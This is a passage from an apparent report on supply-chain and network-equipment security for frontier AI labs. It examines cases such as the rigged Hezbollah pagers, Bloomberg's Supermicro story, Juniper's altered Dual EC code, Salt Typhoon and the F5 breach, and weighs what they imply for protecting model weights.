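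The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a small Taiwanese manufacturer. Its founder, Hsu Ching-kuang, said the company had not made them but had licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a Budapest firm that was responsible for designing and manufacturing the model. Hsu also remembered that BAC's payments had been strange and had come through the Middle East. But BAC had no factory. The Hungarian government described it as a trading intermediary and said the pagers had never been in Hungary. BAC's chief executive told NBC News that the company was only a go-between.

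The New York Times, citing intelligence officers, reported that BAC was an Israeli front and that at least two more shell companies hid the people behind it. BAC also supplied ordinary pagers to other customers, which made it look like a real business. Journalists traced part of the sale to a small Bulgarian company, but Bulgarian authorities said no such pagers had passed through the country. Taiwanese prosecutors closed their investigation in November 2024 without charging anyone. The full chain of companies between the Israeli producers and Hezbollah is still not public.

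Retired officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described the sale on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that December. They said Mossad had hired a saleswoman whom Hezbollah already knew from her work with Gold Apollo, and that she did not know she was working for Mossad. If this is right, even a buyer who insisted on dealing with a familiar person would have been falsely reassured. The officers spoke with their faces hidden and were proud of the operation, so they may have embellished some details.

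Reports differ on when the pagers arrived. Some put the first small deliveries in 2022 and most of the rest in 2024, so Hezbollah carried them for between a few months and two years. The Washington Post reported that Israel began supplying the walkie-talkies in Lebanon much earlier, in 2015, and used them to eavesdrop for nine years. They carried the name of the Japanese company Icom, but Icom said it had stopped making that model in 2014 and that the devices lacked its anti-counterfeiting seal.

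The explosions revealed the operation. According to several press accounts, Israel acted when it did because it feared Hezbollah was about to discover that the pagers had been altered.

### Which kind of ownership would have helped

The NSA could have intercepted the routers just as easily if the buyer had owned the design. Cisco owned its designs and still lost control of its products once the courier collected them. A domestic factory would have helped Syria's telephone company, because the equipment would never have crossed a border, but Syria could not realistically have built modern backbone routers. The company needed control over how its equipment was shipped, which is part of operation, the cheapest of the four kinds of ownership.

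Buying anonymously would have made the NSA's work harder, because the agency had to know which boxes were going to Syria. The unnamed target of the 2013 operation had also revealed itself through its buying habits. A frontier lab could hide only small orders this way, because no one can disguise the delivery of tens of thousands of accelerators to a data centre that appears in satellite photographs. But it could buy the switches and management servers for its most sensitive network through an unrelated company, or pick them at random from a distributor's stock.

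Custody suits large shipments better. A lab can send its own staff to collect the equipment at the factory gate and stay with it until it is inside the lab's building, which costs little compared with the servers. This removes the easiest opportunity for interdiction, but the risk of bribery or of tampering at the factory remains. The lab may still detect a beacon by monitoring outgoing connections.

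Neither measure would have helped Crypto's customers, who received exactly what the factory had made. For cases like this, the Swiss oversight committee, GPDel, makes a real argument for owning the supplier. It found that Crypto had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and concluded that the state could only be sure of secure encryption from a domestic industry. In its view, suppliers should develop and produce their devices in Switzerland and be demonstrably Swiss-owned.

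The committee's own findings partly undercut this. Crypto was a Swiss company that developed and built its machines in Switzerland, and a different Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. Switzerland differed from Crypto's other customers because its specialists could test the machines they bought and influence the design. The committee called this expertise indispensable. Having a domestic supplier made the expertise easier to use, but any customer with good cryptographers could have had some of the benefit, as Syria briefly did when one engineer repaired its machines.

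Checks on who owned Crypto would probably have failed, since even the Swiss police, who had the power to question its directors, could not find out. A government might have protected itself by refusing to buy anything sensitive from a company that couldn't show who owned it. Changing suppliers was also risky. According to former officials cited in the Daily Herald article, the CIA later used money from Crypto to buy a second encryption company and prop up a third. A lab that splits its orders between two vendors should therefore check that they don't have the same hidden owner.

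Checking the seller was the best of the cheap measures against the rigged pagers. Buying discreetly didn't help Hezbollah, since Israel had set up the seller for this one customer, and guarding the shipment would only have protected devices that were already rigged. But a call to Gold Apollo would have revealed that another firm made the pagers, and the seller would have found it hard to arrange a visit to that firm's factory. Icom could have said that it no longer made the radio model. Such enquiries were difficult for Hezbollah because sanctions and secrecy pushed it towards middlemen. An AI lab can ask the manufacturer directly to confirm serial numbers and authorised sellers. It is most at risk during a shortage, when it may be tempted to buy spare parts or cheap components such as transceivers from a broker it doesn't know.

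Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, has proposed much narrower national control than Harris and Harris describe. According to The Intercept, Weaver wants the US government to buy computers designed so that only the central processor has to be trustworthy, and to require American companies to make that processor in America. The other parts could come from China, and even contain implants, and the system would still be secure. Weaver argues that iPhones already work in roughly this way. An AI server is harder to build like that because its accelerators, memory and network all handle the model. Still, if designers can make a server secure without trusting a particular component, nobody has to own that component's supply chain.

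In 2009, the US intelligence agencies thought it was already extremely difficult to keep foreign hardware and software out of sensitive networks. Even if the government managed it, they wrote, adversaries could still work through front companies in the United States and insiders at American firms.

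## Reported implants that were never shown: Supermicro servers and Chinese power equipment

The public knows about the altered routers, the Crypto machines and the pagers from secret documents, former officers or the devices themselves. No comparable evidence supports the best-known story of a spy chip in data-centre servers, or the claims that Chinese manufacturers hide electronics in power equipment. Harris and Harris used the claim about transformers in their argument for control. The server story, if true, would closely resemble the attack on BMCs that they fear.

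### What Bloomberg reported about Supermicro

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that China's military had hidden tiny spy chips on the motherboards (main circuit boards) of servers sold by the Californian company Supermicro. According to *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* (Meyer, 2018), Bloomberg alleged that the spies had added the chips during manufacture in China, disguised them as an ordinary component, and could use them to take over the servers remotely. Security testers supposedly found the first chips while examining servers from Elemental, a video-compression firm that Amazon was about to buy. Bloomberg also reported that Apple had found others in 2015 and that Amazon had found more in its Chinese data centres. It said that about 30 American companies were affected and that a secret US investigation had been running for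 three years.

Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources, including six current and former senior national security officials and people inside Amazon and Apple. It later said, in a statement quoted by The Intercept, that the sources had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks", so it is unclear how many of the 17 knew anything about a chip. The day after Bloomberg published the story, Krebs (2018) noted that nobody else had corroborated it.

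The same journalists made new allegations in February 2021, which Data Center Dynamics summarised. They alleged that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending network data to China because of hidden chips on Supermicro boards, that Intel had a similar incident in 2014, and that the FBI had been monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees since 2012. One security executive told Bloomberg that the US Air Force had described the chip in a briefing, and that it was part of the board's design rather than a later addition. The theory was that Chinese agents had infiltrated Supermicro or one of its contractors, and Bloomberg did not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

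### The denials and the audit

The companies denied the 2018 story in unusual detail. Apple (2018) stated that it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. Its best guess was that the reporters had confused their story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver (software that operates a hardware component) on a single Supermicro server in a lab. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that it had commissioned only one outside security review of Elemental, that the review had found no altered chips, and that Bloomberg had never seen it. AWS also denied finding anything in China.

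Companies have an interest in denying a breach, but Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress, where a lie would have carried serious legal risk. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* also reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre each had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements. This is weaker than a finding that nothing happened. Other officials went a little further. Supermicro (2021) quotes Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, as saying "we've seen no evidence" of manipulation. The NSA called itself "befuddled" in 2018, and in 2021 it told Bloomberg that it could not confirm that the newly alleged incident had occurred.

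Supermicro also hired outside investigators, and told customers that they had tested a representative sample of boards, including the type pictured in Bloomberg's article, and found no malicious hardware (Supermicro, 2018). Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the firm as Nardello & Co. It tested boards in current production and versions sold to Apple and Amazon, examined software and design files, and found no unauthorised components or outgoing signals. Supermicro paid for the audit, and Engadget (2018) pointed out that spies could have planted chips in particular units rather than whole batches. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against widespread tampering than against tampering with a few servers.

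Eight years after the first article, nobody has publicly produced an altered board. This was already a main reason for doubt when Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, argued that a photograph of the chip would have surfaced if it had been planted in large numbers. The 2021 article didn't supply one either. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, quotes the security researcher Matt Tait, who thought "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" wasn't enough for such a big story, given how blunt the denials were. Bloomberg has stood by its reporting and, as of 2021, had not retracted the first article.

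Bloomberg's 2018 story is probably wrong as told, though it may be based on something smaller. Supermicro acknowledged in 2021 that an Intel employee had once raised a question that the company couldn't verify, and that it had replaced an old website for software updates with a more secure one. The update site and Apple's infected driver both involve software, which an attacker can corrupt without access to a factory.

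Nicholas Weaver, the researcher who proposed making only the central processor in America, dismissed the story but thought an attack like the one described would have worked. According to Data Center Dynamics, Supermicro moved manufacturing out of China because of customers' concerns, while continuing to deny that anything had happened there.

### Chinese transformers and xAI's Memphis site

Transformers convert high-voltage electricity into a form a data centre can use. Harris and Harris wrote that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". The earliest public event behind this claim seems to be US authorities' 2019 seizure of a Chinese transformer on its way to a substation in Colorado. According to Oligarch Watch's *Musk’s AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, the reasons for the seizure remain classified.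 It shows that officials were suspicious, but not what they found.

The Daily Beast's *Musk’s AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* reports that in 2021 the US National Intelligence Council judged that China's position as the leading supplier of advanced transformers, circuit breakers and inverters "creates cyber vulnerability risks". That judgment concerns what dependence on China makes possible, so the public evidence for electronics actually hidden in a transformer is weak, although the government may know more than it has disclosed.

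In July 2025, Anthropic warned that AI developers who depend on imported parts could suddenly lose their supply and be easier to hack. It added that backdoors were "periodically identified in energy components produced in China", as Oligarch Watch reports. Anthropic named no product or incident. Its remark came two months after a widely repeated Reuters story about Chinese inverters and may be based on that story, so it doesn't add independent evidence. The Daily Beast then paraphrased the remark as a much broader claim about Chinese products in the AI supply chain generally.

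Oligarch Watch had better evidence for its narrower claim that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had bought Chinese transformers. Customs records showed that an xAI affiliate had imported 2,218 metric tons of them since October 2024, in at least eight shipments, for the Colossus data centre in Memphis. Nothing in the records suggests that anyone had tampered with the transformers. xAI had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million at the time, and its only reply to The Daily Beast was "Legacy Media Lies." It had also bought transformers from a South Korean company that builds some of its components in the United States. Musk has called transformers one of the industry's main bottlenecks, and a lab in a hurry will tend to buy whatever is available.

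A power transformer never handles model weights, so the main danger from a rigged one is a shutdown. Harris and Harris told Time magazine about an attempted attack on an unnamed component that could have put an AI data centre out of action for months. They didn't identify the site or the attacker, so outsiders can't check the story or tell whether a supplier was involved. Spare transformers and a second site would limit the damage either way, and would also help when a transformer fails on its own.

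### Undocumented radios in inverters

Inverters turn the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that most equipment uses. Most of the world's supply comes from China. Makers build in remote access for updates and maintenance, and utilities usually install firewalls to stop the devices from communicating directly with China.

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had taken some Chinese inverters apart and found communication devices that the product documents didn't list (Mcfarlane, in *Ghost in the machine?*). The story relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters could not establish how many of either the experts had examined. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article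 "short on fact and long on innuendo". The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements", according to pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025).

A report of undocumented components in energy equipment imported into Denmark seemed at first to support the story. In early June, however, the trade group Green Power Denmark ruled out any link with the American inverters, according to pv magazine India's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026).

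The US Department of Energy had its national laboratories inspect about 30 inverters. They found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). In two cases the laboratories observed communications that differed from the official documentation, but they judged the differences not malicious. Reuters's sources might have been describing discrepancies like these. Reuters reported the department's conclusion in February 2026 and noted that the analysis had gone to some companies in the industry but not to the public.

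This is the best evidence available on the inverters, and it counts against the original claim, but a sample of 30 can't rule out rare tampering. Suppose the laboratories had picked their inverters at random and could recognise every hidden device. If one inverter in ten contained a device, the chance that none of the 30 had one would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). If one in 100 did, the chance would be about 74%.

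The US government restricted inverters anyway. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters that can communicate remotely, though companies could keep selling models it had already approved, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The rule applied to imports from every country, not only China (PV Tech, *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*). The Chinese embassy had objected to the plan as an "overstretching of the concept of national security" (Ma, 2026, *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*). In August the FCC narrowed the restriction (Casper, 2026, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*).

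Some restriction could be justified even if no inverter contains a secret radio, because a manufacturer, or a hacker who breaks into its systems, could misuse the inverter's documented remote access. An operator can remove much of the danger without replacing the inverter by blocking or tightly controlling this access.

### Why missing proof is hard to read

Victims and intelligence agencies have reasons to keep quiet. In 2009, US intelligence agencies said that their uncertainty about supply-chain attacks came partly from the "unwillingness of victims and investigating agencies to report incidents". Bloomberg alleged in 2021 that US officials had left many suspect servers unaltered so that China wouldn't notice they knew. Officials would keep quiet if that were true, but they would also have nothing to disclose if the story were false, so their silence isn't evidence for it. The secret would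 also have been unusually hard to keep, since engineers at some 30 companies could have come across a chip, whereas Crypto's owners told only a few people their secret.

Inspection is difficult as well. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer whom Bloomberg quoted and who doubted its story, told The Intercept that a server has dozens of components with firmware and hundreds of active components. To be sure that a server is clean, an inspector would have to take it apart destructively and compare it with a perfect reference, which he called "difficult to impossible" to define. In a 2012 passage on an internal wiki, the CIA warned that practical methods might never detect subtle changes made inside a chip. Bloomberg described a separate object on a circuit board, which somebody could have photographed, so the lack of a photograph is strong evidence against its claim. A lack of proof is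 much weaker evidence against claims of changes inside a chip.

Attackers also have easier options. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that tampering at the design or manufacturing stage is highly risky for the attacker and that many less risky alternatives exist. Intercepting a single shipment, as the NSA did, risks discovery much less than altering thousands of boards, which gives thousands of people a chance to find an implant. FitzPatrick added that most organisations have plenty of weaknesses that attackers can exploit without a supply-chain attack. These are good reasons to start with a low but nonzero estimate of the likelihood of factory implants.

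### Weighing a rare threat against common ones

A buyer can't wait for certainty, but it can compare threats by multiplying the chance of each by the loss it would cause. The figures below are invented to show the method.

| Threat | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder with a stolen password disrupts work | 30% | $10 million | $3 million |
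| Hackers copy the weights through a software flaw | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million |
| A state copies the weights with the help of an implant | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million |

The implant is 300 times less likely than the stolen password, but its expected loss is a third as large, so the lab shouldn't ignore it. Which defences are worthwhile depends on their price. Monitoring outgoing traffic for $2 million a year would save $10.5 million if it halved both kinds of theft. Inspecting a sample of servers for $200,000 would save $500,000 if it prevented half the implant attacks. A chip factory would save $1 million, even if it cost the lab only $100 million a year and ruled out implants completely.

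Nobody knows the chance of an implant, so the disputed stories could change a buyer's estimate. A buyer who believed Bloomberg might put it at 1% a year instead of 0.1%. Inspection would then save $5 million a year, and the buyer should probably do more of it. The factory would save $10 million a year, still far less than its cost. It would pay for itself only if the chance reached 10% a year, a hundred times the first estimate. A lab can therefore decide against buying a factory without settling whether Bloomberg was right.

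The answer depends more on the size of the loss. Someone who considers superintelligence a weapon of mass destruction might put the cost of a stolen model at $100 billion. Eliminating implants would then be worth $100 million a year, and a perfect factory would just break even. But theft through software flaws would have an expected cost of $2 billion a year, so the lab should still spend on software security first.

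The chances also change as a lab improves its defences. In 2009, US intelligence agencies expected rivals to turn to "resource-intensive tactics" such as tampering to get around the extra security on classified networks. A lab that has closed most of its software holes should therefore raise its estimate for implants and redo the calculation.

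## Network equipment breached through its software: Juniper, Salt Typhoon and F5

State hackers have repeatedly taken over network equipment through its software, without touching the hardware. The evidence for this is much better than for the Supermicro chips, because vendors and governments have acknowledged the breaches, and in one case outsiders could examine the altered code.

Juniper, Salt Typhoon and F5 are well-documented examples of three different failures, and they suggest how a lab that built its own switches would fare. At Juniper, attackers broke in and changed the company's software before customers installed it. The Salt Typhoon hackers used known flaws that telecom operators had left unpatched. At F5, attackers changed nothing but stole source code (the human-readable text of its programs) and notes on flaws the company hadn't fixed yet.

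### Altered code in Juniper's firewalls

On December 17, 2015, the Californian network equipment maker Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen devices. These were firewalls, which control what traffic may enter a network. They also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic so it can cross the internet safely. The unauthorized code included a secret password that gave full control of a device and a change that could let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic.

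Researchers around the world immediately began reverse-engineering the software. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) compared dozens of ScreenOS versions from nearly a decade and found that the change behind the decryption problem had replaced little more than one number.

That number mattered because of how ScreenOS made its encryption keys. Keys have to be unpredictable, so a device produces them with a random-number generator. ScreenOS used Dual EC, a generator designed by the NSA, which relies on a fixed public number called Q. Whoever chooses Q can do so in a way that gives them a matching secret, which lets them predict the generator's output, including the keys. No one has publicly shown a way to predict it without that secret. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out the danger in 2007, but Juniper still added Dual EC to ScreenOS in 2008, with its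 own Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that Q with theirs, and Juniper distributed the intruders' Q in official releases for the next three years.

Checkoway and colleagues confirmed the danger on a device they bought. They installed a Q whose secret they knew, set up three kinds of VPN connection, and decrypted all three.

Juniper had assured customers in 2013 that they were protected because it had generated its own Q and passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator. Neither safeguard worked. Juniper has never shown that it chose its Q in a way that left nobody with the secret, and because of an apparent programming error, the second generator never ran in the default configuration. An accredited laboratory had certified ScreenOS to a US government standard without noticing the error, and several experienced researchers who knew that the code probably contained a bug also missed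 it at first. Testing a device's output would not have exposed the intruders' change, since the output looked just as random as before.

### What Juniper left unexplained

Checkoway and colleagues consider Juniper's own changes in 2008 more consequential than the tampering in 2012. The release that introduced Dual EC also included several other changes that were necessary to exploit its weakness, and as far as the researchers know, Juniper's engineers made all of them.

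Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) offers an explanation for the choice of Dual EC. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the Pentagon, a major customer, had made it a condition of some future contracts. Some engineers were worried, but the company went ahead. Juniper has confirmed only that it added the generator "at the request of a customer", according to a letter from members of Congress that Rep. Lynch's office published.

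Bloomberg also attributed the tampering to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. According to its report, the group stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper discovered the theft but mistook it for an attempt to steal trade secrets. It didn't realise that the hackers had returned soon afterwards and altered the code on the server where it prepared new releases. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

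Bloomberg, which also published the Supermicro story, again relied on unnamed people, but this time its reporters had seen a document, and anyone could check that the software had changed. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) confirmed the central point, that the attacker could read and change the source code and had bypassed the measures that protected its integrity. The company blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" without naming a country, and withheld further details for competitive reasons.

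Bloomberg's sources dated the secret password to a second break-in in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues traced it to a version of the software released in April 2013. The earlier date is probably more reliable because it comes from the software itself.

Nobody has publicly established whose traffic the intruders read. Juniper warned customers that they had no way to find out, and by 2021 no victim besides Juniper had come forward. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had a "lessons learned" report, then said it couldn't find the report. It is also unclear whether anyone held the secret for Juniper's original Q. Anyone who did could have read customers' traffic from 2008, four years before the tampering. Juniper's first repair, in 2015, restored the original Q, and the company removed Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

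### Salt Typhoon and the telecom operators

In 2024 the public learned that hackers had penetrated major telecom operators. Security companies call the group Salt Typhoon, and Western governments say it works for China. The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 13 countries issued jointly that August. The agencies had observed the campaign in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and elsewhere, and traced it back to at least 2021. The hackers also targeted government, transport, hotel and military networks. The agencies concluded that the stolen data could help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world.

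Salt Typhoon concentrated on the large routers in operators' backbones and on the routers that connect operators to their customers. It could breach them over the internet once they were in use, whereas the NSA had to intercept a parcel to alter equipment on its way to Syria.

The agencies reported that Salt Typhoon was having "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that nobody had yet seen it use a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch. One flaw on the agencies' list had been public since 2018. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint cyber security advisory on worldwide network compromises* also describes the group as relying mainly on such weaknesses.

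The agencies did, however, describe the hackers' entry methods as a "critical information gap". Investigators often didn't know how a break-in had started, so they may have missed some zero-days. But known flaws were evidently enough for much of a worldwide campaign. The listed flaws were in products from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Ivanti, all American companies, so banning Chinese vendors would not have removed them.

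Patching its own devices well did not always protect an operator. The hackers moved between networks through compromised devices and trusted connections, including private links between two providers or between a provider and its customer. They were willing to break into a device whose owner didn't interest them if it gave them a route to someone who did. They also changed router settings so they could return. Installing a patch after such a break-in closes the original hole but may leave the intruder another way in.

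### An unfinished clean-up

Public counts of Salt Typhoon's victims are imprecise. TechRadar's *US warns Chinese tech firms may have ties to notorious cyber espionage* reports hundreds of victim firms. The number of people and organisations affected must be much larger, since one telecom operator carries traffic for many of them.

The extent of the clean-up is also unclear. In August 2025 the agencies were still urging operators to search for intruders, and noted that the hackers sometimes returned to the same systems. An operator that doesn't know how the hackers got in can't be confident that it has shut them out.

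A year later, a bipartisan investigation in the US House of Representatives found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the country despite federal efforts to push them out. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. Chinese experts dismissed the accusations as baseless and said they reflected a misunderstanding of how global communications work (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*). The experts have a point about the routes, because internet traffic crosses many companies' networks and a carrier can appear on a route without taking part in an attack. Their objection doesn't affect the finding that the carriers still had equipment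 in the US.

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the US government received a warning around 2022 that weaknesses in national telecom networks had created a "perilous" situation. The agencies later estimated that the Salt Typhoon hackers had already been active for about a year by then.

Another Chinese-linked group, Volt Typhoon, built a new network of hacked devices after a US crackdown, and the operation had been running for three years when researchers described it in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*). The hackers switched rapidly from one compromised device to the next and got into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). A lab that built and maintained its own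 equipment perfectly would still face attacks launched from devices that other people had neglected.

### F5 and the stolen source code

F5, a Seattle company, makes the BIG-IP product line, which many large organisations place in front of their applications. BIG-IP devices spread incoming traffic across servers, filter it and control who may log in. F5's customers include government agencies and 85% of the Fortune 500.

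On October 15, 2025, F5 disclosed in a regulatory filing that state hackers had gained long-term access to its systems. The hackers copied part of the BIG-IP source code and information about flaws that F5 had not made public (SiliconANGLE, *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files*, 2025). They also took configuration details for a limited number of customers, according to RH-ISAC's *F5 States Threat Actors Accessed Undisclosed BIG-IP Flaws and Source Code*. F5 had discovered the intrusion on August 9 but delayed the announcement at the US Justice Department's request.

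Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) reports, citing people F5 had briefed, that the hackers entered in late 2023 through F5's own software, which its staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. The hackers then did almost nothing for more than a year. Companies often delete their security logs after about a year because storage is expensive, so if an intruder waits that long, the record of the break-in may be gone. The people briefed blamed Chinese state hackers, and a Chinese official called the accusation groundless. F5 declined to comment on this account, but in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) its security chief, Christopher Burger, admitted that the company's controls had been "uneven".

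After the breach became public, CISA ordered federal agencies to identify and update their F5 products within a week. CISA warned in its emergency directive that the stolen code could give the attacker a "technical advantage", according to FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). A senior US official spoke of potentially "catastrophic" compromises (Bloomberg Government, *US Warns of ‘Catastrophic’ Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach*, 2025). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also issued an alert, though it had no indication at the time that the breach had affected any customer's network.

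F5 said it had found no sign that the hackers had altered its source code or its process for building and releasing software. Two security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, supported this finding after their own reviews. Although F5 hired both firms, their support is considerably better evidence than the company's word alone. If the finding is right, F5 avoided what happened to Juniper, and its customers' main worry is that the hackers can study the code for weaknesses at leisure.

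Attackers have exploited F5 products since then. In March 2026 the New Zealand NCSC's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) warned of attacks through a flaw that lets outsiders run their own code on the device. F5 had originally classed the flaw as able only to disrupt service. It had already fixed the flaw in versions that it urged customers to install after the breach, so customers who did were protected. The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, counted more than 14,000 APM systems reachable from the internet that April, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026). Some of those may already have been patched, so the number of vulnerable systems may have been lower.

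In September 2026 attackers used a different flaw before F5 had released a fix (Constantin, *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM*, 2026). CISA gave federal agencies three days to act, and official notices named neither the attackers nor the victims (The Hacker News, *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026). The public evidence doesn't establish a link between these attacks and the stolen code, and attackers also find serious flaws in network equipment without stealing anything. This uncertainty is part of the harm, because customers can't tell when the stolen code is no longer useful to the thieves.

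### Would a lab that built its own switches escape?

A lab that wrote its own switch software would no longer be exposed to a break-in at Juniper or F5, but attackers could target the lab's own development process instead. Juniper sold security products and had more than 9,000 employees in 2020, yet it shipped the intruders' code for three years. Most frontier labs, at an estimated SL2 to SL3, are unlikely to guard a release server better than Juniper did.

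A lab that built its own switches would have some advantages over Juniper. One break-in at Juniper potentially gave access to banks, telecom companies and military agencies, whereas a break-in at the lab's switch team would give access only to the lab. Spies with no particular interest in AI would have no reason to attack it, though a state that wanted the lab's model weights still would. The lab could also refuse a questionable algorithm more easily than a vendor that depends on a large customer, unless the lab itself wanted defence contracts.

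A lab that ran its own private software would lose the outside scrutiny that a widely sold product attracts. Researchers could work out what happened to ScreenOS because anyone could buy a NetScreen device, but few outsiders would ever see the lab's software. This loss is easy to exaggerate, though, because the researchers only started looking closely after Juniper's announcement. By then, the intruders' number had been in public releases since 2012.

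Ownership helps least with unpatched flaws. Salt Typhoon succeeded where operators had not installed existing fixes or had left other avoidable weaknesses. A lab with its own switches would have to find and fix the flaws itself, as Hewlett Packard Enterprise must with iLO. The F5 breach is almost a direct test of whether ownership prevents such attacks. F5 designed BIG-IP, knew it better than any customer and could have patched it first, yet hackers got in through F5's own badly protected copy, if the people it briefed are right.

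The best technical argument for an in-house switch is that its software could be much smaller. Commercial routers have features for thousands of customers, and every feature may contain a flaw. A lab could write only the features it needs. It can get part of this benefit from commercial equipment by turning off unused functions and keeping the management controls off the internet. This costs far less than developing a switch.

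A lab that wrote its own switch code would again exchange one risk for another. It wouldn't have to wait nine weeks for a vendor to disclose that the code had been stolen, but it would have to detect the theft itself, which took F5 well over a year. The code would probably also sit on the same company network as the lab's other secrets, so an intruder who broke in to steal the model could take the code too and use it to get back in later. Keeping the code secret would slow down an attacker who didn't have it, but the switch's security shouldn't depend on that, because F5's and Juniper's code was also secret until somebody stole it.

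A lab with enough engineers might still have good reasons to build its own switches, such as cost or speed. As a security measure, building them mainly makes sense for a lab that can already protect its source code and patch its existing equipment promptly. Otherwise, the money would be better spent on those two tasks.

### Links between a lab's data centres

A lab that trains or runs models at several sites has to send data between them, often over fibre that a telecom company owns or operates. When the lab copies a model to another site, it sends the weights out of the building itself, so a thief doesn't have to get them out. A two-terabyte model crosses a 400-gigabit-per-second link in about 40 seconds, and anyone who recorded the traffic would have the whole model if they could decrypt it.

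After Salt Typhoon, a lab should assume that a hostile state can record everything on its carrier's network, even if the carrier is reputable and in a friendly country. Owning the fibre would keep the traffic off the carrier's routers, but someone could still tap the cable between sites, and few labs could buy private routes over long distances. Encrypting everything before it leaves the building protects against a compromised carrier at much lower cost.

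Encryption moves the risk to the device that does the encrypting. The spies could in principle decrypt traffic from the altered NetScreen devices just by listening, so monitoring for unusual outgoing connections would not have revealed them. Patching doesn't protect traffic that has already been recorded, so someone who captured it in 2013 could still decrypt it after Juniper's repair in 2015. These risks are a reason to avoid relying on one vendor's encryption, for example by pairing two encryptors from different makers, and to send weights between sites as rarely as the work allows.

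The lab also has to protect its sites from each other. Salt Typhoon moved along private links because the networks at each end trusted them, and a lab shouldn't trust the links between its own sites by default either. Each site should accept only the connections it expects, so that an intruder at a small, poorly guarded office can't reach the main training cluster. Edge routers need the same care as BMCs, with prompt patches and an isolated management network. The lab should also store its security logs on separate machines for several years, because the hackers who breached F5 apparently planned to wait until the company deleted its logs, which it kept for a year.

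## Inspecting or banning a supplier: Huawei in Britain and the United States

A buyer that doesn't trust a supplier and can't own it can inspect the supplier's equipment or stop buying it. Britain and the United States both faced this choice over Huawei, a Chinese company that became one of the world's largest telecom equipment makers. The United States excluded Huawei, while Britain inspected its products for a decade, with more access than almost any customer gets, but still decided to remove it from 5G networks.

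### The evaluation centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved its programme of work. Its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they received clearance, which typically took six months.

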